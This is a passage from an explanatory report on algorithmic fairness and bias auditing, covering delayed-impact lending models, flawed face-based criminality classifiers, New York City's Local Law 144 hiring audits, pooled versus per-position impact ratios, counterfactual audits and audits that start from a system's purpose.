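Fairness rules can contain hidden simplifications too. Most compare groups at a single moment, for example by selection rates or error rates, and leave out how the decision affects people afterwards. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) adds one later step, in which a borrower repays or defaults on a bank loan and their credit score changes.

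In their simulation, repayment adds 75 points to the score and default removes 150. If p is the chance of repayment, then

average change in score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150

The expected change in score is zero when p, the probability of repayment, is two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average. Approving a loan for a borrower with a 60% chance lowers their score by 15 points on average, even though they will probably repay.

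If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its break-even point is an 80% chance of repayment. A bank that cares only about profit would therefore refuse everyone whose score a loan would lower on average, but it would also refuse people with a 70% chance of repaying, whose scores would rise by 7.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking bank can't reduce a group's average score as long as the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers'.

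Now suppose that a regulator requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. An invented bank has 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 10 |
| 70% | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 360 | 70 |

Without the rule, the bank lends to everyone with a 90% chance of repaying, which is 60% of group A and 10% of group B. With the rule, it could lower group A's rate or raise group B's. If a repaid loan earns a profit of 1, lending to one more percent of group A adds nine good loans worth an average of 0.5 each, or 4.5 in total. Lending to one more percent of group B adds one loan, which loses at most 1.5. The bank therefore does best by lending to 60% of both groups, and 30 of its loans to group B go to people with a 50% chance of repaying. Those people lose an average of 37.5 points each.

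| Lending policy | Share of group B that gets a loan | Average change in score across group B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 10% | +5.25 |
| Best for group B's scores | 30% | +6.75 |
| Equal lending rates | 60% | −4.5 |

Some extra lending helps group B, but the rule pushes the bank to lend beyond the point where it helps. This is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses little by lending to it too freely.

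Liu and colleagues ran a similar calculation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the same rule did not lower their average. A different rule, which requires the bank to approve the same share of each group's *good* borrowers, did not lower the average in either case. But Liu and colleagues also prove that neither rule is always better, and that each can raise or lower a group's scores. An auditor who knew only the two groups' lending rates could not tell whether scores would rise or fall. Dobbe and colleagues argue more generally that two situations can look identical in a snapshot and still call for opposite judgements about fairness.

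The lending model is itself a prototype that covers only one step and assumes that refusing a loan leaves the applicant's score unchanged. The changes of 75 and 150 points are illustrative, and a credit score is only one measure of how a loan affects someone's life. The model also usually assumes that the listed repayment chances are correct. Suppose the bank's records understate group B's chances, and the 70 people listed at 50% really have a 70% chance of repaying. The bank would make the same loans under the equal-rates rule, but group B's average score would rise by 9 points instead of falling by 4.5. Liu and colleagues say that errors of this kind strengthen the case for fairness rules. A bank that cited their paper to oppose such a rule would first have to show that its records were accurate.

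They also propose a more direct approach, raising the disadvantaged group's scores as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would lend to 30% of group B and give up the profit from 10 repaid loans. This approach requires knowing how loans affect scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) relaxes that requirement with a method that learns from records of the outcomes of earlier decisions.

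### Looking for criminals in photographs

The kidney and lending models were built to answer sensible questions, since kidneys filter at some rate and borrowers repay or default. The prototype that Wu and Zhang (2016) defend in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* was not, because it tried to identify criminals from their faces. They had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, labelled 730 as criminals and 1,126 as non-criminals, and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two apart. The best was right 89.51% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "non-criminal". They argued that a computer, unlike a human judge, brings no prejudice to the task, and concluded that software can infer criminality from a face.

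The labels were doubtful. The paper's abstract describes the first group as convicted criminals, but 330 of the 730 were suspects whom the police still wanted. Its counts of violent and non-violent offenders, 235 and 536, add up to 771, not 730. Even accurate conviction records would have been a poor guide to criminality, because police and courts may treat people differently according to how they look. In reply to critics, Wu and Zhang admitted that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight".

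*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) argues that no better labels exist. It describes five photographs of the same man, taken before he ever thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to, after he does it, in prison and after his release. Labeling the first one "criminal" implies that people are born criminals and that it shows in their faces. Changing the label at any later point implies that his face changes then. What counts as a crime also depends on the place and year, as with marijuana in the United States.

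Wu and Zhang's classifier could have scored well without detecting anything about crime. The photographs of criminals came from the police, while those of non-criminals came from the internet, most of them taken by organisations such as estate agents and law firms for their websites. Any consistent difference between these sources would let a classifier sort the photographs. Wu and Zhang removed the backgrounds, standardised the brightness and added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 76.88%. But noise does not remove facial expressions. They found that the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller in the criminals' photographs. A faint smile for a company website could produce the same difference by widening the mouth. Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiles but not for subtler expressions.

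They also repeated the experiment with random labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not merely memorised the photographs. It does not rule out that the classifiers were recognising the photographs' sources, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to source as well as to crime. A useful test would take both groups' photographs from the same source.

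A later paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy, had the same flaw and also misread a standard dataset. Bowyer and colleagues explain that it used a public collection of police mugshots as its examples of criminals. American police take a mugshot when they arrest someone, before any trial, and the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" do not appear in the collection's README file. All the mugshots were scans of printed photographs in one file format, while the other pictures showed live people and were in another format. To show how easy it is to tell such sets apart, Bowyer and colleagues used a simple classifier to accurately separate 1,721 mugshots from 1,721 faces in a different public collection. One of the paper's authors told them that the journal would retract it.

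Wu and Zhang defended themselves partly by calculating how little their classifier would reveal about any one man. They put China's crime rate at 0.36%. At that rate, 100,000 men would include 360 criminals, and the classifier would flag 320 of them. It would also flag 7% of the other 99,640, or 6,975 men. Only 4.39% of those flagged would be criminals. Stinson writes that the classifier mislabels non-convicts more than half the time, which does not match the 7% that Wu and Zhang report. But if the police used it on the general population, the great majority of the people it flagged would be innocent.

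Wu and Zhang said that they strongly opposed any practical use, that their interest was purely academic and that machine learning is neutral. A press release for a different paper, quoted by Bowyer and colleagues, instead promoted software intended to help law enforcement prevent crime. The software could supposedly identify criminals from a photograph with 80% accuracy and "no racial bias". The university withdrew the release after an outcry.

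Stinson considers Wu and Zhang negligent because they could easily have found evidence of discrimination in criminal justice and accounts of Francis Galton's discredited 19th-century attempts to identify criminal types in faces. Stinson also places the bias in the choice of problem, which took the point of view of the police. A disclaimer cannot correct that bias or prevent others from building on the work. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Kalluri and co-authors traced how computer-vision papers lead to patents for surveillance technology.

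### Who can check which assumption

The researcher's defence is strongest for assumptions that only the user can check. A university laboratory cannot know which cutoff a hospital will choose ten years later. It is much weaker for facts that only the researchers know, such as how their staff decided who was Black. The work therefore has to be divided:

| Assumption | What the authors should test or state | Who should check again before use |
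|---|---|---|
| The label means what its name suggests | Who assigned it, by what rule, and whether it coincides with something irrelevant, such as the source of a photograph | Anyone who reuses the dataset |
| The sample resembles the people affected | Who was missing, and how the model performs on a separate population | The organisation that will use the model, on its own cases |
| Errors are small where they matter | Errors for each group across the whole range, as well as the average | Whoever sets the cutoff |
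| The decision changes nothing afterwards | Which later effects the model leaves out | The organisation, by following people after its decisions |

Dobbe and colleagues add that researchers should examine how their training and background affect the way they formalise a problem, and should consult experts in the field and the people the system will affect. Conferences can require some of this. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, told authors to include a statement about the wider impact of their work. But a table of errors near a GFR of 20 would have helped a transplant programme more than a general statement about society.

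Responsibility for the second check also has to be clear. The kidney researchers' work reached patients through the organisations that wrote the guidelines, the laboratories that reported the estimates, the network that set the transplant cutoff and the hospitals that applied it. A hospital could reasonably assume that someone earlier in the chain had compared the estimates with direct measurements. The network was in the best position to ask for that comparison because it chose the cutoff, where an error would make a patient lose waiting time. The same applies when a developer builds on someone else's component, as the Duke team did with the face generator inside PULSE.

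These checks need something to compare the model's output with. Researchers could tell that the kidney equation was off by 5.1 points because they had measured GFR directly. The face classifier has no equivalent measurement, so neither its developers nor a police force could establish that it works.

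## What do audits of outcomes alone catch and miss?

An audit of outcomes compares only the share of each group that a system selected, so it needs no independent measurement of the truth. An outsider who has those shares can do the audit without seeing the model, the training data or the specification.

The method also works whatever the cause of the bias. The retailer's impact ratio of 0.70 would be the same whether the cause was hostile managers, a poor target or an unlucky seed. This is useful when a company keeps its methods secret or experts disagree about causes, but the retailer cannot work out what to change from the ratio alone. The main test of this approach is a New York City law that requires employers to commission audits of outcomes and publish the results.

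### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year.

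The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains which tools count. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The employer must also do one of three things with that output:

- rely on it alone
- give it more weight than any other criterion
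- use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law would cover the retailer, because nobody looks at applicants who score below the threshold. It would not cover an employer that gave the score and an interview equal weight. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it also excludes software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

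The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve or list auditors. A vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure one took place.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In DCWP's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal larger disparities than either category alone. In another DCWP example, where a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants,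 but 0.33 for Asian women.

If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity at the top of the range. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If recruiters interview only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 are from group A, the selection rates are 18% for group A and 2% for group B, a ratio of 0.11.

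The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Auditors may not use software to guess the missing information. The law does not require them to examine age or disability.

Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio and requires no particular action when a ratio is low, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, looks for a ratio below 0.8 (the four-fifths rule) and a statistically significant difference. The retailer could publish its ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144.

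### Compliance and enforcement

A study described in Consumer Reports' *New Research* checked 267 employers and found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices telling applicants about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their use of it falls outside the definition. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell which explanation is correct. The title *Null Compliance* refers to this problem.

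Most of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is usually fair, because employers can choose what to reveal. According to Consumer Reports, the researchers suspected that companies were posting good results and withholding bad ones. A published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to withhold the audit, even if that breaks the law.

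The agency rarely caught companies that did this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city's 311 hotline misrouted 75% of test calls about these tools, according to N'dure's account of the same report.

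According to a summary of the Comptroller's findings reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. Without disclosure, applicants often do not know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Enforcement that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss the employers who disclose least.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The article is about the agency's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is developing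 a more concrete strategy for regulating how AI affects workers and consumers. Better enforcement would produce more published audits but would not correct weaknesses in how auditors calculate the ratios.

### How pooling hides bias

One weakness is that an auditor may combine different jobs. Suppose an employer uses the same software to fill two:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
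|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50, against women |
| Job two | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.33, against men |
| **Both jobs pooled** | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio shows no disparity, although each job has a large one. A woman who applied for job one had half a man's chance of selection, and she gains nothing from the software having selected women at a higher rate for a job she did not apply for.

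Pooling jobs can also produce a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants for one job and 10% for another, men and women alike. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women apply for the second, the employer selects 50 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40 when the jobs are pooled, but 1.0 within each job.

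DCWP's rule allows even more pooling. An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and DCWP's FAQ says the employers need not have been hiring for the same type of position. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on such an audit as long as it gave the auditor its own records.

There is a respectable reason for pooling, which is that small samples make it hard to tell a disparity from chance. The usual test divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

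z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. A z of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. With 100 applicants in each group, the retailer's rates of 50% and 35% give z = 2.15, so the disparity is significant. With 40 in each group, the same rates give z = 1.36, which is not. A small employer that analysed every job separately might therefore never find a significant disparity, even if its software was very unfair. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing pooled results alongside those for each job.

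### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can conceal. It uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games, on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who scored 0.5 or more got a recommendation. The others, 41.8% on average, would probably never have their applications read by a person.

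Researchers at pymetrics had already published a pooled analysis that found no disparity large enough to prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The vendor recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so every ratio was at least 0.90. They then examined each position separately, using those with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race:

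| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Share of positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had matched the most-selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

"Adverse impact" here means a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have had adverse impact against Black applicants. With it, only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so the pattern is not due to chance.

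Sorting positions by type of occupation did not reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 16.7% of the individual positions had adverse impact against them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, though they note that this may conflict with New York's guidance. Federal guidelines already treat each job separately. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the employer bears the legal risk, not the vendor. An employer that relies on a vendor's pooled audit could therefore be liable for a disparity that the audit did not show.

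The records predate New York's enforcement of Local Law 144, so the pooled analyses were not audits under that law, although they used the same ratio. The study covers one vendor and one unusual kind of test. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the researchers probably undercounted the affected positions. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so the disparities justify an investigation but do not prove illegal discrimination.

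The study also gives a good reason to measure outcomes. pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it had funded inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Yet records of real applicants showed that many positions still had a disparity. Someone who had checked only the training process might have concluded that the system was fair.

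An auditor cannot determine the cause from these records. A model that selects people who resemble current employees may reproduce the employer's past hiring patterns. The cause could also be the choice of employees used as examples, the games or the training method. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to retrain models with different examples or targets, as the researchers did with the hospital software.

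Impact ratios also do not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found rejections consistent with independent decisions. An audit of one employer cannot detect whether the same people are rejected everywhere, because that requires following applicants across employers.

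### Changing one attribute at a time

An impact ratio applies to a group, so a rejected applicant cannot use it to determine whether the software treated them unfairly. A counterfactual audit can partly answer that question by changing a name or protected attribute and comparing the two scores, as the language-model experiments with résumés did.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies the idea to every decision a system makes:

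1. The auditor divides the inputs into merit features, such as education, and protected features, which include attributes such as race and anything the auditor considers a close proxy for them.
2. The system scores the applicant as usual.
3. The auditor resets the protected features to the values of an advantaged group, leaves the merit features alone, and has the system score the applicant again.
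4. The first score minus the second is the shift. If the two scores are on opposite sides of the threshold, the auditor flags the decision for human review.

Barach tested this on a model trained to predict which people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, treating a high predicted income as a successful application. The model was severely skewed, with an impact ratio of 0.08 for women. One rejected applicant scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the protected features reset. Resetting them changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, and the rest were acceptances that became rejections.

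Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if reviewers had chosen cases by group membership. This comparison favors the method because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection disappears when the protected features are reset, which is the change the method makes. An auditor with both scores already knows which rejections those are and could review that 0.9% directly. The experiment shows that the method can sort decisions efficiently by its own definition of harm, but not that it finds everyone the system treated unfairly.

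In Barach's results, reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio only to 0.45 for women and from 0.39 to 0.58 for non-white people. Much of the remaining disparity came through education and working hours, which Barach had classed as merit features although they are correlated with sex and race.

The retailer could run into the same difficulty. Suppose its model ignores gender but subtracts 5 points for each year an applicant has spent out of work, and a woman who took two years off to raise a child scores 54 when she needs 60. Changing her gender leaves the score at 54, so the audit finds nothing. If the auditor treats the career break as a proxy for gender and resets it to zero, she scores 64 and the audit flags her rejection. The result depends on whether the auditor considers the break a qualification or a proxy. A career break might predict job performance, and the auditor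 cannot tell from the software's scores whether it does.

A counterfactual audit will also miss a badly chosen target, because it tests only whether certain inputs change the prediction. In Barach's experiment, a model with every effect of race and sex removed would still select people for their likely income. Neither a counterfactual audit nor an impact ratio would have revealed that the hospital software disadvantaged Black patients. An auditor would think to compare the software's scores with patients' health only after asking what the software was for.

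Counterfactual audits are still valuable because anyone who can submit inputs to a system and see its answers can run one, even in areas that no regulator covers. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views and make everyday choices for them. They found 506 situations in which the choices differed significantly between groups. For example, characters described as Native American or Pacific Islander chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, less often than white, Black or Asian characters. The researchers kept generating situations until they found differences, so the number doesn't measure how common such differences are, but it does show how much outsiders can discover without a model's training data or code.

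### When the model changes after the audit

Local Law 144 allows an employer to rely on an audit for a year. That is reasonable if the software stays the same, but many employers now rent a language model from a provider, which can change or withdraw it at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit of such a model is still accurate a year later.

In an audit, Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins, and the university was either a famous one, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one in the same country. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

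Of the four models in the first audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available to Facchini under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical to the last character, but the pattern of bias had changed significantly. The table gives some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations:

| Effect of the founder having | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
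| An elite university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| A French name instead of a white American one | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| A Chinese university instead of an American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| A woman's name instead of a man's | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |

The evidence is strongest for the pattern as a whole. When Facchini used a stricter test that allows for differences between individual names, no single effect had changed significantly. The 2025 responses also include no record of which model produced them, so their attribution to GPT-4.1 relies on the program that sent the requests. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced it, but either would make the old audit inaccurate.

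Replacement models also differed from their predecessors. DeepSeek's preference for elite founders shifted from larger investments toward more frequent ones. In 2025, the old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,400 more. In 2026, the new model funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,400 more. An auditor who tracked only investment size would have reported that the bias had fallen by two thirds.

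The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across every provider and date. When Facchini tried six models on six pitches, the advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. An old audit may therefore still show auditors what to look for, even when its numbers are out of date. Facchini chose this effect because it was large enough to track over time, and does not claim that favouring elite universities is unfair.

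Employers cannot rely on providers to tell them when an audit has expired. The providers promised between zero and six months' notice before withdrawing a standard model, which is less than the year for which a New York audit is valid. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months, but each gave only three months for the model in the study. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash under the old name. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's answers indicated the change.

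Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact model version behind every response, and that a change of model trigger a new audit regardless of when the last one took place. An employer could also run a model on its own computers, where it changes only when the employer decides. Employers that keep renting a model can save their test cases and rerun them after each change. In Facchini's design, this takes 5,400 requests per model and requires no more access than the employer already has as a customer.

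## What does an audit look like that starts from the system's purpose?

Rerunning saved test cases can show that a system has changed since its last audit, but not whether it was ever predicting the right thing. An auditor has to start with what the organisation wants to achieve to find that out, then trace each later choice to the people it affects. The table describes such an audit, with a row for each point where bias can enter.

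| Origin of bias | Record to demand | Test to run | Finding that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Who set the purpose, which alternatives they considered and who could have refused | Compare the system with the process it replaces, a simple rule and a lottery | Nobody with authority approved the purpose, or a simpler method does as well with less harm |
| Target | The ideal target, the actual target and the reason for any difference | Compare groups on the ideal target at equal scores | One group does better or is worse off than another at the same score |
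| Data | Who collected and labelled the records, and whom they leave out | Compare the records with the people the system will score, and have a second person label a sample | A group is missing, or similar cases have different labels |
| Learning procedure | The objective, settings, seeds and discarded models | Retrain with other seeds and methods but the same target | An equally accurate model has a clearly smaller disparity |
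| Threshold | The cutoff, who chose it and what each kind of error costs | Calculate each group's error rates at this cutoff and at others | The disparity exceeds the stated limit, or nobody stated one |
| Use | Logs of searches, human decisions and model versions | Follow each group through every stage, by type of job and by year | A group drops out at some stage and nobody can justify it |

A missing record in the second column is also a failure, because no one can check the choice without it. It usually makes sense to start with the top rows. If an auditor knows that the hospital software should predict illness but its model predicts costs, comparing random seeds for that model would waste time.

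Many of these tests compare small groups, such as older women applying for one kind of job. Ferrara found that fixed limits often flag small groups by chance and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara's alternative uses a standard significance test for large groups and, for small ones, Bayesian statistics, which work better with few cases. It also calculates the smallest disparity it could detect in a group of a given size. If that is larger than the disparity the auditor is worried about, the result is inconclusive, not a pass.

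### Comparing the target with the purpose

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, has the most detailed instructions for the target row. Its four steps are to list the organisation's algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, and give someone permanent responsibility for oversight.

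The auditor begins screening by writing down the ideal target, which is what the algorithm should predict, and the actual target, which is what it does predict. The actual target can be hard to discover. In the guide's main example, the staff who use a "risk engine" can say only that it predicts risk, and the auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts the next year's medical costs. To find the ideal target, the auditor asks the staff what decision the score helps them make.

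Obermeyer and colleagues give several examples from American health care:

| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the difference may cause bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts, depending on race and insurance |
| Prediction of missed appointments | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more obstacles to coming |
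| Prediction of new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code in an insurance record | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer |

To test for bias, the auditor sorts people by score and compares the groups' averages on the ideal target at each score level. This test revealed the hospital software's bias.

The retailer can apply this to people it has already hired. Its ideal target is doing the job well, and it can measure that approximately by the share of callers' problems that each employee solves. Suppose it finds the following:

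| Score when hired | Stayed a year, group A | Stayed a year, group B | Problems solved, group A | Problems solved, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 65% | 65% | 70% | 76% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 75% | 75% | 74% | 80% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85% | 85% | 78% | 84% |

The scores predict who stays equally well in both groups, so an auditor who checks them against that target finds nothing wrong. But group B employees in the lowest score band solve more problems than group A employees in the next band up. The 0.6 threshold therefore holds group B to a higher standard. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model to predict problems solved, as the researchers did when they replaced cost with chronic conditions.

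This measure could also be biased, for instance if managers give one group the harder calls. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with several measures of the ideal target, because each is likely to have different faults. The retailer also can't include the applicants it rejected, so the comparison doesn't cover scores below 0.6.

No automatic check can detect a wrong target, because a person has to say what the right one is. Automatic checks are more useful when the target is right but the predictions are poor for one group. For example, pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, were less accurate for Black patients, probably because their developers had relied mainly on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say that wrong targets were far more common than this second problem in their work with dozens of organisations. Those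 organisations were mostly in health care and had sought help, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

The right comparison also depends on the decision. In emergency triage, an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm, but missing a critical condition can kill the patient. So at one hospital, doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the researchers looked for these in patients' records. The existing triage tool identified these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients.

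Another organisation wanted to find diabetics with high blood sugar and offer them help with diet and exercise. A model trained on everyone would have treated patients who had never had a blood test as healthy, much as one of the police-search models treated unsearched pedestrians as carrying nothing. The organisation instead trained the model only on patients with test results, used it to score everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to untested patients with high scores.

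### Seven stages in Barcelona

For the last row of the table, the best example is an audit of Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 of its records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one analyst.
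3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search words.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist from them.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The agency's records included candidates' sex, age, country of origin and education, the vacancy's sector, salary and contract type, and how far each candidate got. They did not include qualifications or work experience, and 24% lacked the candidate's sex. Nobody had recorded the analysts' search words, their reasons for rejecting people or the profiles that TalentClue left out. The agency also did not systematically collect information on what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. The vendor did not reveal how TalentClue matches and ranks people, even to the agency.

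Galdón-Clavell used an official survey to compare the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. The audit then used impact ratios and significance tests to compare groups' shortlisting rates, and broke the results down by sector, salary, contract, education, age and year.

Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out to an impact ratio of 0.93. The shortlists were less equal:

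| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly for the better-paid and full-time jobs. The gap was also wide among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of the women and 13.3% of the men.

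Some of the inequality was present before shortlisting. The process matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries €1,147 a year lower, on average, than those matched to men. Women had lower-paid matches in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

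People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of the city's labour force but did not appear in the records. They may never have registered, employers or analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An audit that compared only the applicants on file would not have revealed their absence.

The results for some smaller groups are less reliable. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, or about 10 of 285 records, compared with 11.89% for men. None of the 285 reached an employer, but this is weak evidence, because only one or two would have even at the rate for Spanish candidates. The figures for candidates from outside the EU contain an error, because the reported forwarding rate is 0.077%, but one person in a group of 242 is 0.41%.

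Galdón-Clavell could show at which stages the disparities appeared, but not what caused them. Between the match and the shortlist, possible causes include TalentClue's ranking, the analysts' judgement and differences between the candidates themselves. For example, candidates with more education were about 40% less likely to make a shortlist than those who had finished only secondary school, and most candidates in several of the better-educated categories were women. Analysts could also filter candidates directly by sex and age, and a log of each search would have shown whether they did, but no such record was kept.

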